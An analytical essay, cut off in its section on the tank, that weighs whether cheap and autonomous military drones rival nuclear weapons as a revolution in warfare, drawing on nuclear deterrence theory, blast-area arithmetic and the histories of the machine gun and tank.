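# Are cheap autonomous drones a military revolution on the scale of nuclear weapons?

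## What is claimed, and how the claim can be tested

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, controlled by a remote pilot, onboard software or both. Armies have flown drones for decades, mostly for reconnaissance and, in the American campaigns after 2001, to kill individual suspects. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies began turning hobby aircraft into weapons, then building drones by the million, and drones now cause most of the casualties at the front. Iran and the Houthi movement in Yemen have also used cheap drones against much richer opponents.

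Some people rank cheap drones, or the autonomous weapons they may become, with nuclear weapons. Others rank them with the machine gun, the tank and the aircraft. A third group sees them as a cheaper version of the precision weapons that rich armies have had for half a century. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people have different drones in mind or mean different things by "revolution".

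### The weapons

Most of the combat footage from Ukraine comes from first-person-view (FPV) drones. These are small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot flies into the target while watching through an onboard camera. They cost $400 to $500 and have a range of about forty kilometres, according to Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, in an interview reported by the economics writer Noah Smith (*All non-drone militaries are obsolete*, Noahpinion, May 2026). Azhnyuk sells equipment for these drones, but the price he gives agrees with other published figures. The warhead is small. The radio link can be jammed, so many FPV drones now use a trailing fibre-optic cable instead.

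Long-range one-way drones are closer to slow cruise missiles. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which is propeller-driven, can fly roughly 2,400 kilometres and explodes on its target. In *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview from autumn 2025, Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, calls the Houthi versions "flying lawnmowers" and puts their price at $20,000 to $50,000. A newer class, between these and the FPV drone, is built to strike depots and command posts 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front.

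Naval drones are mostly explosive speedboats, though underwater types exist. Ukraine priced its early boats at about $250,000 each, with a range of up to 800 kilometres. The American Reaper, a large reusable drone, costs around $30 million, takes off from a runway and can fly some 1,850 kilometres. It fires missiles, and its crew may be on another continent. An army could buy about 60,000 FPV drones for the price of one Reaper, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

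### From remote piloting to autonomy

In the simplest arrangement, a person flies the drone for the whole mission. Software can take over navigation, so that the drone holds its course when jamming cuts off satellite signals. A more advanced function is terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target on the screen and the software flies the last stretch, even if the link to the pilot fails. Both are forms of partial autonomy, because a human still chooses the target.

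The important distinction is whether a person or the software chooses the targets. Azhnyuk describes a mission in which a soldier marks the enemy's rough location on a smartphone, and the drone flies there, finds people, bombs them, films the damage and returns. The software chooses whom to bomb within the area the soldier marked. This drone would count as an autonomous weapon under the US Defense Department's 2012 definition, which covers any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition includes systems that a supervisor can override.

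Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) point out in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* that people also apply the term to machines that merely react to a preset signal, or that steer towards a target whose signature they have matched. The three researchers would rather ask which functions a computer performs. Horowitz similarly cautions that when American officials use the phrase "human in the loop", they mean that a person is always responsible for the use of force, not that somebody watches the weapon until it lands. A soldier does not supervise a bullet after firing it either.

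A swarm is a group of many drones that coordinate with one another. A thousand drones launched on the same night, each following its own route, are not a swarm by this definition. A drone can also choose its own target without being part of a swarm.

### Three positions

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which more than 34,000 people have signed, brought the comparison with nuclear weapons to a wide public. The letter is more cautious than its reputation suggests, saying only that people have called autonomous weapons a third revolution in warfare, gunpowder being the first and nuclear weapons the second. It also argues that, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power and, before long, for terrorists and warlords.

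The letter defines its subject as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and it excludes "remotely piloted drones for which humans make all targeting decisions". Nearly all the combat evidence since 2022 concerns drones with a human pilot, so it bears on the letter's claim only indirectly. It can show what small warheads do when they arrive and how hard they are to stop, but it is much less informative about a war in which the supply of trained pilots no longer limits how many drones an army can fly at once.

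Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and technology investor, made the claim without qualification in *The Third Revolution in Warfare* (2021): "Autonomous weaponry is the third revolution in warfare, following gunpowder and nuclear arms." He suggested that a swarm of 10,000 drones "could wipe out half a city" and might cost as little as $10 million, or $1,000 a drone. He thought such weapons worse than nuclear ones in one respect, because fear of retaliation restrains a nuclear attacker, whereas a drone attack might be untraceable or might come from a group with no territory to retaliate against. But his example of an autonomous weapon already in service is the Israeli Harpy, which flies to an area, hunts for radar signals and destroys their source. The Harpy dates from the last century and has not revolutionised warfare, so Lee's argument also needs low cost, large numbers and the ability to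 recognise people.

Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, made a different comparison in April 2024 when he spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment". He was hosting a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that drew officials from 144 countries, according to The Decoder's *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons in "Oppenheimer moment"*. AFP's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* (2024) quotes the conference summary, which used the phrase for a time when geopolitical tension threatens to push a scientific breakthrough "down a very dangerous path". This claim is about timing and means that governments should write rules before the weapon spreads. One can accept it without believing that a drone does anything like the damage of a nuclear bomb.

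The second position is that drones are a revolution of a kind armies have been through before. Horowitz calls the change "precise mass". For about fifty years, he argues, rich militaries gave up numbers for accuracy. Now precision guidance is old and widely available, commercial factories can make the parts, and software automates more of the work, so nearly any country and some militant groups can have both. Horowitz says this has changed the character of war, but he avoids the word "revolutionary" because he remembers the 1990s debate getting "buried under the weight of how to define" it.

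In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, argues that large numbers of affordable, precise weapons, the growing difficulty of moving troops unseen and the speed at which both sides adapt together meet the criteria for a revolution. He does not rest his case on autonomy, and writes that fully autonomous weapons "are still immature". David Petraeus, a retired American general and former CIA director, holds that warfare is "changing in revolutionary ways", according to the summary accompanying *The Future of War*, a September 2026 podcast from the British defence institute RUSI. He wants armies to overhaul everything from doctrine to personnel.

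In Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society*, from November 2025, Noah Smith called the change drones are bringing to war "just as profound as the Industrial Revolution" or the arrival of gunpowder. The following May he wrote that "every military that is not centered around drones is obsolete". Smith says he is no expert in military technology. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, describes "the largest revolution in military affairs in history" in Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*. Taken literally, his claim would rank AI and drones above nuclear weapons, although he is talking about the whole network of sensors, software and weapons rather than the drone alone.

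The third position is that drones are an evolution in warfare. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones "do not by themselves produce the revolutionary effects" that enthusiasts credit them with. A footnote restricts the study to drones of more than 600 kilograms, the class of the Reaper and the Turkish TB2, although the study is often cited as if it covered all drones.

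Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), did look at small drones in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024). She found that drones had transformed the battlefield in Ukraine, "but in an evolutionary rather than revolutionary fashion". Her reasons were that humans still piloted most of them, no broad network connected them, small warheads have local effects, and each side quickly copied the other. The study covers the war only to August 2023. Pettyjohn also wrote that drones that are more autonomous and better connected might "truly revolutionize warfare", so she and the signatories of the 2015 letter could both turn out to be right.

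*Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz 2025) is harder to classify. James Wirtz, a scholar of strategy, regards drones as "the next phase" of a revolution that began with the precision weapons of the 1970s, and he expects a later technology to overshadow them in turn.

### What counts as a revolution

Historians and defence analysts have used the word "revolution" for two different things. The larger is the military revolution, an idea that Michael Roberts, and later Geoffrey Parker, used to explain how firearms changed early modern Europe. They argued that the new way of fighting transformed the capacity of states and the political order, as well as battle itself.

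The smaller idea is the revolution in military affairs, or RMA. Soviet theorists of the 1970s and 1980s saw that sensors, computer networks and long-range precision weapons could work as one system, which they named the reconnaissance-strike complex. They expected it to give whoever built it first an advantage of more than ten to one. Andrew Marshall, who headed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and his colleague Andrew Krepinevich adapted the idea, arguing that new methods and organisations often matter more than the technology. The American victory over Iraq in 1991 became the standard example of an RMA.

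Even for the smaller idea, the answer can depend on the definition. Al Majalla's *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* gives a loose one from the defence writer Christian Brose, which requires only that disruptive technologies overtake existing military concepts. Drones very probably meet it already. A stricter definition, which Wirtz takes from Michael Vickers and Robert Martinage, requires sudden change that will "render obsolete or subordinate existing means of conducting war". Whether drones meet that one depends largely on what counts as "subordinate". Tanks and artillery are still in use in Ukraine, so they are not obsolete, but someone could reasonably argue that they now play a supporting part.

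Zagorodnyuk's own test is whether established doctrines stop working, so that an army that sticks to them becomes uncompetitive. He thinks railways and the telegraph fail this test because they transformed supply and command but didn't change the basic logic of battle. CNAS also uses a lower category, "military innovation", meaning a change in practice that makes forces significantly more effective. Pettyjohn agrees that drones meet this lower standard. Her view is therefore closer to Zagorodnyuk's than their titles suggest, and some of their remaining disagreement is due to the two and a half years of war between the period she studied and his article.

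Smith expects drones to remake societies, so his claim belongs with those of Roberts and Parker. Nobody can check it yet, because such changes can take centuries. By Smith's account, firearms were in wide use by the 1400s, but the giant gunpowder armies came only in the 1600s.

The comparison with nuclear weapons sets a much higher standard than any definition of an RMA. The theory of the nuclear revolution holds that nuclear weapons changed the purpose of armed force, because neither side could protect itself from destruction.

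### Five tests

It seems more useful to ask directly how far a weapon shifts power between states. The answer depends on five things: how much one attack can destroy, whether defence works, who can get the weapon and how fast, whether it changes who wins wars, and whether it changes which wars states dare to fight.

Destructive power comes first because it determines how much a state can gain by threatening to use a weapon. A state that can destroy a city in an afternoon can make demands of a stronger enemy without defeating its army. Ganascia and colleagues' main objection to the phrase "third revolution" was that gunpowder and the atomic bomb greatly increased firepower, while autonomy by itself adds none. Lee's 10,000-drone swarm is in effect a reply that many drones can substitute for one large explosion.

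Whether a defence works depends partly on how many weapons get through and how much damage each one does. Petraeus says that defenders can now bring down 90 per cent of drones but that there is "no defence" against swarms (Hauschild 2026, *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*). If defenders stopped 90 per cent of 1,000 small drones, there would be 100 small explosions, but if they stopped nine of ten nuclear warheads, the remaining one could still destroy a city. By Horowitz's figures, the US Navy fired $2 million missiles at Houthi drones worth $20,000 to $50,000, spending 40 to 100 times what the attacker spent. A country may not be able to afford such a defence for long, even if it stops every attack.

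Who can get drones, and how fast, could affect the distribution of power. If drones give poor states and armed groups what only rich states used to have, "century-old links between wealth and power might weaken or disappear", as Calcara and colleagues write in describing a case they go on to reject. Gilli and Gilli, in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, doubted that this would happen, because many countries would struggle to use the technology in military operations. Fast spread would also limit the advantage of having drones first. Horowitz notes that being first helps most when a weapon is expensive and purely military, like stealth aircraft. A weapon made from commercial parts soon reaches the other side as well.

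The effect of drones on who wins needs a separate test, because a weapon that both armies have may do most of the killing without changing the outcome. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, wrote that drones would not determine who wins the war in Ukraine. Petraeus thinks the race to build swarms could. Casualty figures alone cannot settle this disagreement. A war whose outcome is hard to explain by differences in numbers, money, training or allies would be more useful evidence.

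The last test is whether drones make wars more or less likely to start. Nuclear weapons are supposed to have made great powers more careful with one another, but many people fear that drones do the reverse. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, describes a common worry among scholars and policymakers that weapons which reduce the risks and costs of war will lead states to use force more often in a crisis. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) adds that human passions are likely to make machine wars "easier to start, harder to finish". Zagorodnyuk, however, thinks that drones favour the defender for now, and a government may decide not to launch an invasion that looks likely to stall.

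## Theory: what made nuclear weapons different

According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, one bomb can destroy a city, no defence can stop every bomb, and enough bombs will survive a surprise attack for the victim to hit back. Two nuclear-armed states can therefore devastate each other without winning a battle, so a war between them makes no sense for either. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, had worked out most of this within months of Hiroshima, and Thomas Schelling, Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis developed it during the Cold War. Some steps in this argument could also hold for cheap drones, but others very probably can't.

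### Why no defence was good enough

*The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) starts from the claim that one to ten bombs could destroy any city in the world. According to Brodie, the Hiroshima bomb completely destroyed about four square miles and did at least substantial damage across 27. New York covered 365 square miles, but he estimated that ten Nagasaki-type bombs would stop it from functioning as part of the American economy.

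Ordinary bombs could also destroy cities, and had just done so across Europe and Japan. Some American air force officers told reporters that two days of routine bombing would have had the same effect on Hiroshima. Brodie agreed, but pointed out that this would have taken at least 500 bombers, and that the same 500 bombers carrying atomic bombs could destroy 500 cities like Hiroshima.

Brodie's argument about defence drew on the V-1, the pilotless German flying bomb, which was probably the closest thing in the Second World War to a Shahed. On the defenders' best day, 28 August 1944, they shot down 97 of the 101 V-1s that approached England. Had the four that reached London been atomic bombs, Brodie wrote, the survivors would not have thought the record good. A city survives bombardment partly by stopping missiles and partly by absorbing the ones that arrive. London absorbed some 2,300 V-1s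 in eighty days without serious harm to its vital services, but no city could absorb atomic bombs, so the defence would have to be almost perfect. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of 100 warheads, the defenders would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one, assuming that chance is the same for every warhead and independent of the others.

Brodie also expected the bombs to be cheap. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, thought each one too expensive to risk on a doubtful sortie. Brodie cited an estimate by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb's design, that the cost would fall to about $1 million, less than the price of two B-17 bombers. If a country had 5,000 bombs and needed 500 to reach their targets, it could then accept losing nine out of ten. People now make much the same argument about drones, that an attacker can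 tolerate enormous losses when each weapon costs little.

### Punishment without victory

If cities are defenceless, the bomb looks like a weapon for aggressors, and Oppenheimer called it one. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the second chapter of the same book, Brodie (1946) replied that this is true only if the aggressor does not have to fear retaliation. A state gains little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before it loses its own. He added that retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack, as long as the attacker thinks there is a good chance of it.

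Suppose victory is worth G to the attacker, retaliation would inflict a loss of L, and the probability of retaliation is q. Attacking is worthwhile only if G is greater than q times L. When L is most of a country's cities, even a one-in-ten chance of retaliation outweighs nearly anything a government could hope to win. Brodie concluded that armed forces, which had existed to win wars, would now have to avert them.

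The argument requires that enough bombs survive the enemy's first strike. A state that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack has what strategists call a second-strike capability. When both sides have one, neither can win by striking first. The theory's proponents expect this to last because a state can hide, harden or disperse its weapons more easily than an enemy can find and destroy them all.

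The economist Thomas Schelling explained how nuclear weapons changed the purpose of fighting. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he distinguished brute force, which takes or holds something, from the power to hurt, which makes someone else give it up and works best as a threat. Armies have always had both, but between roughly equal countries, one army usually had to beat the other before it could harm the people behind it. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, so even the side losing on the battlefield could destroy the winner's cities.

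Schelling thought nuclear weapons were different because of how quickly they could kill, not how many people they could kill. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and he thought the United States could have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, given enough time and persistence. Nuclear weapons can compress a catastrophic war into less time than a man can stay awake, which leaves little opportunity to reconsider or negotiate. Brodie had made the same point, writing that the bomb's essential effect was to "concentrate the violence in terms of time".

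Earlier weapons had failed to do this. Between the world wars, many people expected bombers to terrorise countries into surrender. Schelling saw the V-1 and the V-2 rocket as almost pure attempts to do so, because Germany aimed them at Britain itself rather than at Allied forces. They reached London and killed thousands of people, but Britain did not give way. Schelling wrote that the V-2 needed "a punitive payload worth carrying".

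Waltz (1981), a political scientist, distinguished in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* between defence, which persuades an enemy that an attack will fail, and deterrence, which persuades it that an attack will bring unacceptable punishment. He argued that the threat of punishment deterred few wars before 1945 because the damage threatened by conventional weapons is "distant, limited, and problematic". A government facing such weapons can hope to win quickly, or at least to survive defeat. One facing nuclear weapons doesn't need a close estimate of the balance of forces, because it will be as keen to avoid losing two cities as ten.

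Waltz also borrowed a remark of Brodie's that matters a good deal for drones: "Weapons that do not have to fight their like do not become useless" when better ones appear. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships fight each other. A missile aimed at a city stays dangerous however good the other side's missiles are, provided it survives until it is launched.

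A state defending what it already has usually cares more than the state trying to take it, which gives the defender an advantage in bargaining. Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that mutual vulnerability magnifies this advantage, because if neither side can win by force, the side that cares more about the outcome should prevail. Challenges to the status quo should therefore become rare. Arms races should become pointless, because no lead in weapons brings victory, and allies and buffer territory should matter less. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), Waltz called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace".

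### The dissent

For decades, most scholars of international relations agreed that nuclear weapons had revolutionised world politics, according to the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge's introduction to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*. The best-known recent challenge is *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, which argues that the foreign policies of the major powers in the nuclear age "remain strikingly similar to the policies of the past". *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) reviews it alongside three other sceptical books. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads, competed for allies and kept seeking a military advantage that was worthless according to the theory of the nuclear revolution. Brendan Green, another sceptic, says the superpowers don't appear to have believed the theory.

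Lieber and Press think the superpowers had good reasons to keep competing. A secure second strike is hard to get and can be lost. Arsenals' ability to survive an attack has varied over time, and better accuracy, sensors, data processing and artificial intelligence are now making hidden weapons easier to find. A small arsenal may even endanger its owner. In their account, the modest Soviet force of the 1950s made an American attack less likely in peacetime, but once a war had begun, the United States would have had a strong reason to destroy that force before the Soviets could use it.

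The sceptics also point to the stability-instability paradox, which the strategist Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s. If both sides know that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a smaller one.

Defenders of the theory had earlier answered some of this by saying that they were describing what governments ought to do, and by blaming the arms race on bureaucratic interests and confused thinking. The sceptics reject that explanation. Avey replies more narrowly that all four books concede that major war between nuclear-armed states has become less likely, and that parts of their accounts support the idea that leaders hold back because a limited clash could escalate by accident. He also argues that the pressures to compete differ between nuclear states. *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (2021), a *Journal of Strategic Studies* review of Lieber and Press's book of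 the same title, objects that nuclear weapons alter warfare because they can end civilisation and expose both sides to a shared risk of destruction. That seems right, but it describes what a nuclear war would do and doesn't explain why governments that knew this kept competing.

If Lieber and Press are right, drones have a lower standard to meet. They don't have to end arms races or make alliances unnecessary to rank with nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons didn't do that either. But both camps accept that states which can destroy each other very rarely fight a major war, so drones would still have to prevent major wars. So far they clearly haven't, since Russia and Ukraine kept fighting one after each had begun to build drones by the million.

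The dissent also bears on drones in another way. If better sensors and accurate non-nuclear weapons can threaten a nuclear arsenal, drones might weaken the nuclear stalemate without being anything like nuclear weapons themselves. Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers at their bases made this a practical worry, although submarines at sea would be much harder for drones to reach.

### Nuclear weapons on the five tests

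Nuclear weapons can destroy far more in one attack than any other weapon. According to Gurcan (2013), in *Drone warfare and contemporary strategy making*, the largest conventional bombs of the Second World War held about ten tons of explosive, while the first American hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, released the energy of more than ten million tons. Most strategic warheads today are smaller, at roughly 100 to 800 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the United States and Russia own more than four-fifths of them.

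Defence does not work against a large nuclear attack. A missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take half that or less. A Shahed drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes about eleven hours to cover 2,000 kilometres, which gives defenders time to track and intercept it.

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Waltz counted seven nuclear states in the first 35 years of the nuclear age, including India and Israel, and expected ten, twelve or eighteen some day. There are now nine, since Pakistan and North Korea have joined them. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. The main obstacle to building a bomb is getting fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion.

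Nuclear weapons have done surprisingly little to determine who wins wars. They helped to end the war with Japan, but nobody has used one in war since, and nuclear powers have lost to opponents without them, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 even though most experts assumed that Israel had the bomb. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* (2019) discusses a book by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who find that nuclear threats help states to deter attacks but not to force concessions. A nuclear threat is hard to believe when the stakes are modest, and a state that would lose territory by giving in usually cares more about the outcome than the state making the demand.

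According to the theory, nuclear weapons should have their largest effect on the last test, which wars states dare to fight. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and conventional wars between nuclear-armed states have been very rare. But the effect is limited to certain pairs of states. Nuclear weapons may also have made Russia bolder in 2022, because they discouraged outside powers from sending troops to defend Ukraine.

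Nuclear weapons have thus mainly affected which wars happen, and have decided very few of the wars that were fought. Drones might instead decide many wars without making anyone more careful about starting them. In that case they would matter a great deal, but they would not be a revolution of the nuclear kind.

### Comparing the blast

The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15 million kilograms of TNT. Matching that energy would take about 15 million small drones, each carrying one kilogram of TNT.

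This is much too high as a measure of damage. As Brodie and colleagues explain, a bomb's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its energy. Most of the energy of a huge explosion goes into hitting things near the centre far harder than necessary. Area grows with the square of the radius, so it grows with energy to the power 2/3. Covering the same area would therefore take 15,000,000^(2/3), or about 61,000, one-kilogram charges, which would cost roughly $30 million at $500 a drone. With the 50-kilogram warhead of a typical Shahed, it would take about 4,500 drones.

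The figure of 61,000 isn't reliable either. It leaves out the gaps between the circles, which would take about a fifth more charges to cover. It is also based on all of the bomb's energy becoming blast, when only about half of a nuclear explosion's energy does. Correcting the second error alone would reduce the number to about 38,000.

Much of the other half of the bomb's energy was heat, which started fires across Hiroshima, and the bomb also gave off radiation that killed people for weeks. Small charges would not produce heat or radiation on anything like that scale. At equivalent distances, the pressure from a one-kilogram charge also lasts only about 1/250 as long as the pressure from the bomb, and a wall that gives way under a long push may survive a very short one. So 61,000 charges could produce the same peak pressure over the same area but leave many more buildings standing.

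If the defenders intercept 90 per cent of the drones, the attacker has to launch 610,000 for 61,000 to arrive. Accuracy reduces the number needed, because a drone that can find a fuel tank, a transformer or a person does not have to flatten the surrounding block. Area is therefore a poor measure of such a weapon's effect, and for some purposes a few hundred accurate drones might achieve more than the comparison suggests.

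Time is the hardest thing to include in the calculation. A V-1 carried about 850 kilograms of explosive, so by the same formula some 680 of them had the blast area of one Hiroshima bomb, and the 2,300 that hit London had the blast area of more than three. V-1s killed roughly 6,000 people in Britain over a whole summer, while the Hiroshima bomb killed at least 70,000, most of them within a day. London was a bigger city and the V-1s fell all over it, but its people also had weeks to leave or take shelter, and its firemen could put out one fire before the next began. An attacker with 61,000 drones would have to make them arrive almost together to prevent that kind of recovery. Autonomy could matter to the comparison mainly because nobody has 61,000 pilots to fly them all at once.

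### Which links hold for drones

A survivable second strike is probably the link that transfers best to drones. Drones are small and need no runway or silo, so an army can keep them in ordinary warehouses and launch them from trucks. An enemy would struggle to destroy most of them in one attack. But unlike a nuclear retaliation, which needs no further production, a drone retaliation lasting months depends on factories and imported parts, and these are easier to hit than a submarine.

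In Brodie's argument, it was decisive that some bombs would always get through only because a city could not survive even one. Some drones always get through too, but cities can survive small warheads, so every improvement in the defence against drones reduces the damage.

Whether drones can punish a country without first defeating its army depends on the type. FPV drones have too short a range to hurt many people away from the front, so an army still has to advance before it can use them against people farther away. Long-range drones can fly over the front to cities and power stations, and to that extent they meet Schelling's condition, as the V-2 did. But their payloads are small, which makes L small in the inequality above. Even if retaliation is certain, a government may decide that it can live with the damage. Schelling observed that Churchill was not going to change his decisions in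 1940 for fear of a few casualties.

Drones may still be useful for coercion. Schelling also describes how Britain used aircraft in the 1920s and 1930s to bomb Arabian tribes into submission. The tribes could neither stop the aircraft nor hit back, and Britain's demands were limited. Drones might work similarly against a weak state, or against a strong one with little at stake, such as a distant power that could go home. They seem much less likely to make a country surrender its independence.

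The next step in the argument, that war becomes irrational for both sides, does not hold for drones because it depends on unlimited punishment. Waltz wrote that states in a conventional world are uncertain about winning or losing, while states in a nuclear world are uncertain about surviving. Drones leave governments in the conventional world, where a leader can still hope, perhaps correctly, that better drones, better jamming or more factories will bring victory.

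A stalemate based on drones is also unlikely to last, because drones have to fight interceptor drones, and electronic warfare can make last year's model useless. In this respect, drones are more like the battleships built before 1914 than like nuclear missiles in submarines. A state that could devastate its neighbour with drones this year could not count on being able to do so in three years.

Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. Brodie found the idea of an unidentified nuclear attacker "almost too preposterous to be worth answering", partly because there were only two or three first-rank powers. Many states and groups can obtain drones, and a small team can launch them from inside the country it is attacking. Kai-Fu Lee's worry about untraceable swarms is therefore reasonable, though investigators can often learn a lot from wreckage.

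The loss of a drone is also easy to accept. Schelling compared a contest of nerves to two drivers at a junction, each hoping the other will give way to protect his car or his limbs, and remarked that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle". A threat to shoot down a pilot may make the other side hold back because a life is at stake, but a threat to shoot down a $30,000 drone is a much weaker deterrent.

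Metin Gurcan, who had served as an officer in Afghanistan and Iraq, compares the two weapons on quite different grounds. He was writing about the large, remotely piloted American drones of the time, and argues that they and the atomic bomb both reversed the usual order, in which political aims determine strategy and strategy determines the choice of weapons. The atomic bomb came first, and the United States then created a doctrine of deterrence, a Strategic Air Command and a class of civilian strategists to go with it. Similarly, he thought, the ability to kill individuals from thousands of kilometres away had drawn American policy towards hunting named militants, at the expense of protecting the population. He does not suggest that drones were as destructive as nuclear bombs.

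The parallel is real, but it is fairly weak evidence of equal importance, since railways and radio also reshaped strategy. The two strategies also worked in opposite ways, because nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody uses the weapon, while the drone campaigns consisted of using it repeatedly. Gurcan thought the strikes produced short-term successes but also public anger that helped the extremists. He expected the power of drones to look less irresistible once many countries and terrorists had them too.

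## History: machine guns, tanks and aircraft

People who see drones as a familiar kind of military revolution usually compare them with the machine gun, the tank or the aircraft. All three changed how armies fought, but how far they shifted power between states varied much more, even for a single weapon. The machine gun, for example, contributed to one of the most one-sided battles of the nineteenth century and, sixteen years later, to a stalemate.

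### The machine gun

Richard Gatling, an American doctor, set out in 1861 to design a gun that would make war more humane. Disease caused most soldiers' deaths, and he hoped that armies with more firepower would need fewer men, according to HKS Student Review's *U.S. National Security Policymakers Are Learning (Some Of) The Wrong Lessons*. His gun had a hand crank. In 1883, Hiram Maxim built the first fully automatic machine gun, which used the energy of each shot to load the next. British forces first used Maxim guns on a large scale in 1893, against the Ndebele of southern Africa, who had none.

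On 2 September 1898, Herbert Kitchener's Anglo-Egyptian army of about 26,000 men fought some 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state at Omdurman in Sudan. The Mahdists charged across open ground in daylight and lost roughly 10,000 dead, while Kitchener's army lost about 50. Wirtz quotes a line about the Maxim machine gun that Hilaire Belloc gave a character in a comic poem that year: "Whatever happens, we have got the Maxim and they have not."

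The Maxim was only part of the explanation. Kitchener also had field artillery, gunboats on the Nile, modern magazine rifles and a new railway to supply them, and nobody knows how many people each weapon killed. Colonial armies could lose when their opponents had bought modern weapons too. At Adwa in 1896, an Ethiopian army with imported rifles and artillery routed an Italian one.

By 1914, 31 years after Maxim's invention, all the major armies had machine guns on a similar scale, according to 1914-1918-online's *Machine Gun* (2015). The Germans used theirs more effectively at first because they grouped them by regiment, and this created a myth that they had far more guns than their enemies. On the Western Front a machine gun typically fired about 250 rounds a minute, and several guns could cross their fire over the same ground. *From the Great War to Ukraine* (Dodge, 2026) draws on reports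 from the front by Major Spencer Cosby, the American military attaché in Paris. Early in 1915 a French officer told Cosby that he did not believe an infantry charge could take a machine gun with a reasonable field of fire.

Artillery nevertheless caused more casualties. Storz's *Artillery* (2014) attributes 75 per cent of known casualties in trench warfare to it, although infantry fire caused most casualties when armies were on the move. The British official history, as copied out on an internet forum in melwar's *Casualties due to artillery* (2008), attributed 58.5 per cent of casualties to shells and mortars, 39 per cent to rifle and machine-gun bullets, 2.2 per cent to bombs and grenades and 0.3 per cent to bayonets. German statistics in History Hit's *10 Facts About World War One Weaponry* give 49 artillery casualties for every 22 from infantry weapons in 1914–15, and 85 for every 6 in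 1916–18. No figures separate machine-gun wounds from rifle wounds. Such counts also tend to leave out men who died before reaching a doctor, so they may understate the share of casualties caused by bullets.

A weapon's share of the casualties is a poor guide to its effect on the fighting. Machine guns and barbed wire made it very dangerous to leave a trench, and the men who stayed there were exposed to shells week after week. Without machine guns, fewer men would probably have died from shells as well, because the armies would not have stayed in place for so long. Drones may also matter partly because they deter soldiers from moving, an effect that their share of the casualties doesn't measure.

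Armies countered the machine gun mostly by changing how they attacked. They gave small groups of infantry their own light machine guns and grenades, timed artillery fire to suppress the defenders, and moved from cover to cover. According to 1914-1918-online, the density of German machine guns on the Marne rose ninefold, from 3.5 per kilometre of front in 1914 to 31.5 in 1918. Yet the front finally moved that year, and the defenders held less ground than they had in 1915.

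The machine gun helped European empires conquer people who could not make or buy it. Among industrial powers, it gave a lasting advantage only over countries that couldn't produce enough. Britain and Russia both began the First World War with inadequate factories, and only Britain overcame the problem.

The United States had years to learn from this and largely failed to. Cosby lectured at the Army War College in March 1917, a month before the United States declared war, but the army still trained its recruits for massed attacks with rifle and bayonet. American forces then suffered more than 300,000 casualties in about eleven months of fighting. Dodge, a US defence official, sees the same risk in assuming that Western armies would do better than Ukraine's or Russia's. But he also warns against rebuilding an army around current drones, because methods in Ukraine change within weeks.

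An article from the Hoover Institution, published a little over two years into the war in Ukraine, directly compares drones with machine guns. Both weapons strengthened firepower and defence at the expense of movement, and in both wars soldiers responded with cover and concealment. On this view, manpower and production will settle the outcome, as they did in 1918. The article describes a war in which most drones were still used to find targets for artillery, so it probably understates what drones do now, but its basic comparison still seems sound.

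### The tank

The British army built the tank to cross ground that machine guns had made too deadly for infantry. It first used tanks on the Somme on 15 September 1916, when about a third of the 49 available broke down or got stuck before the attack began. At Cambrai in November 1917 the British sent in more than 370 fighting tanks, along with artillery that opened fire without giving the Germans the usual days of warning. They advanced up to five miles on the first day, but 179 tanks were out of action by nightfall, more from breaking down or getting stuck than from German fire. Ten days later the Germans counter-attacked with almost no tanks and took back most of the ground.

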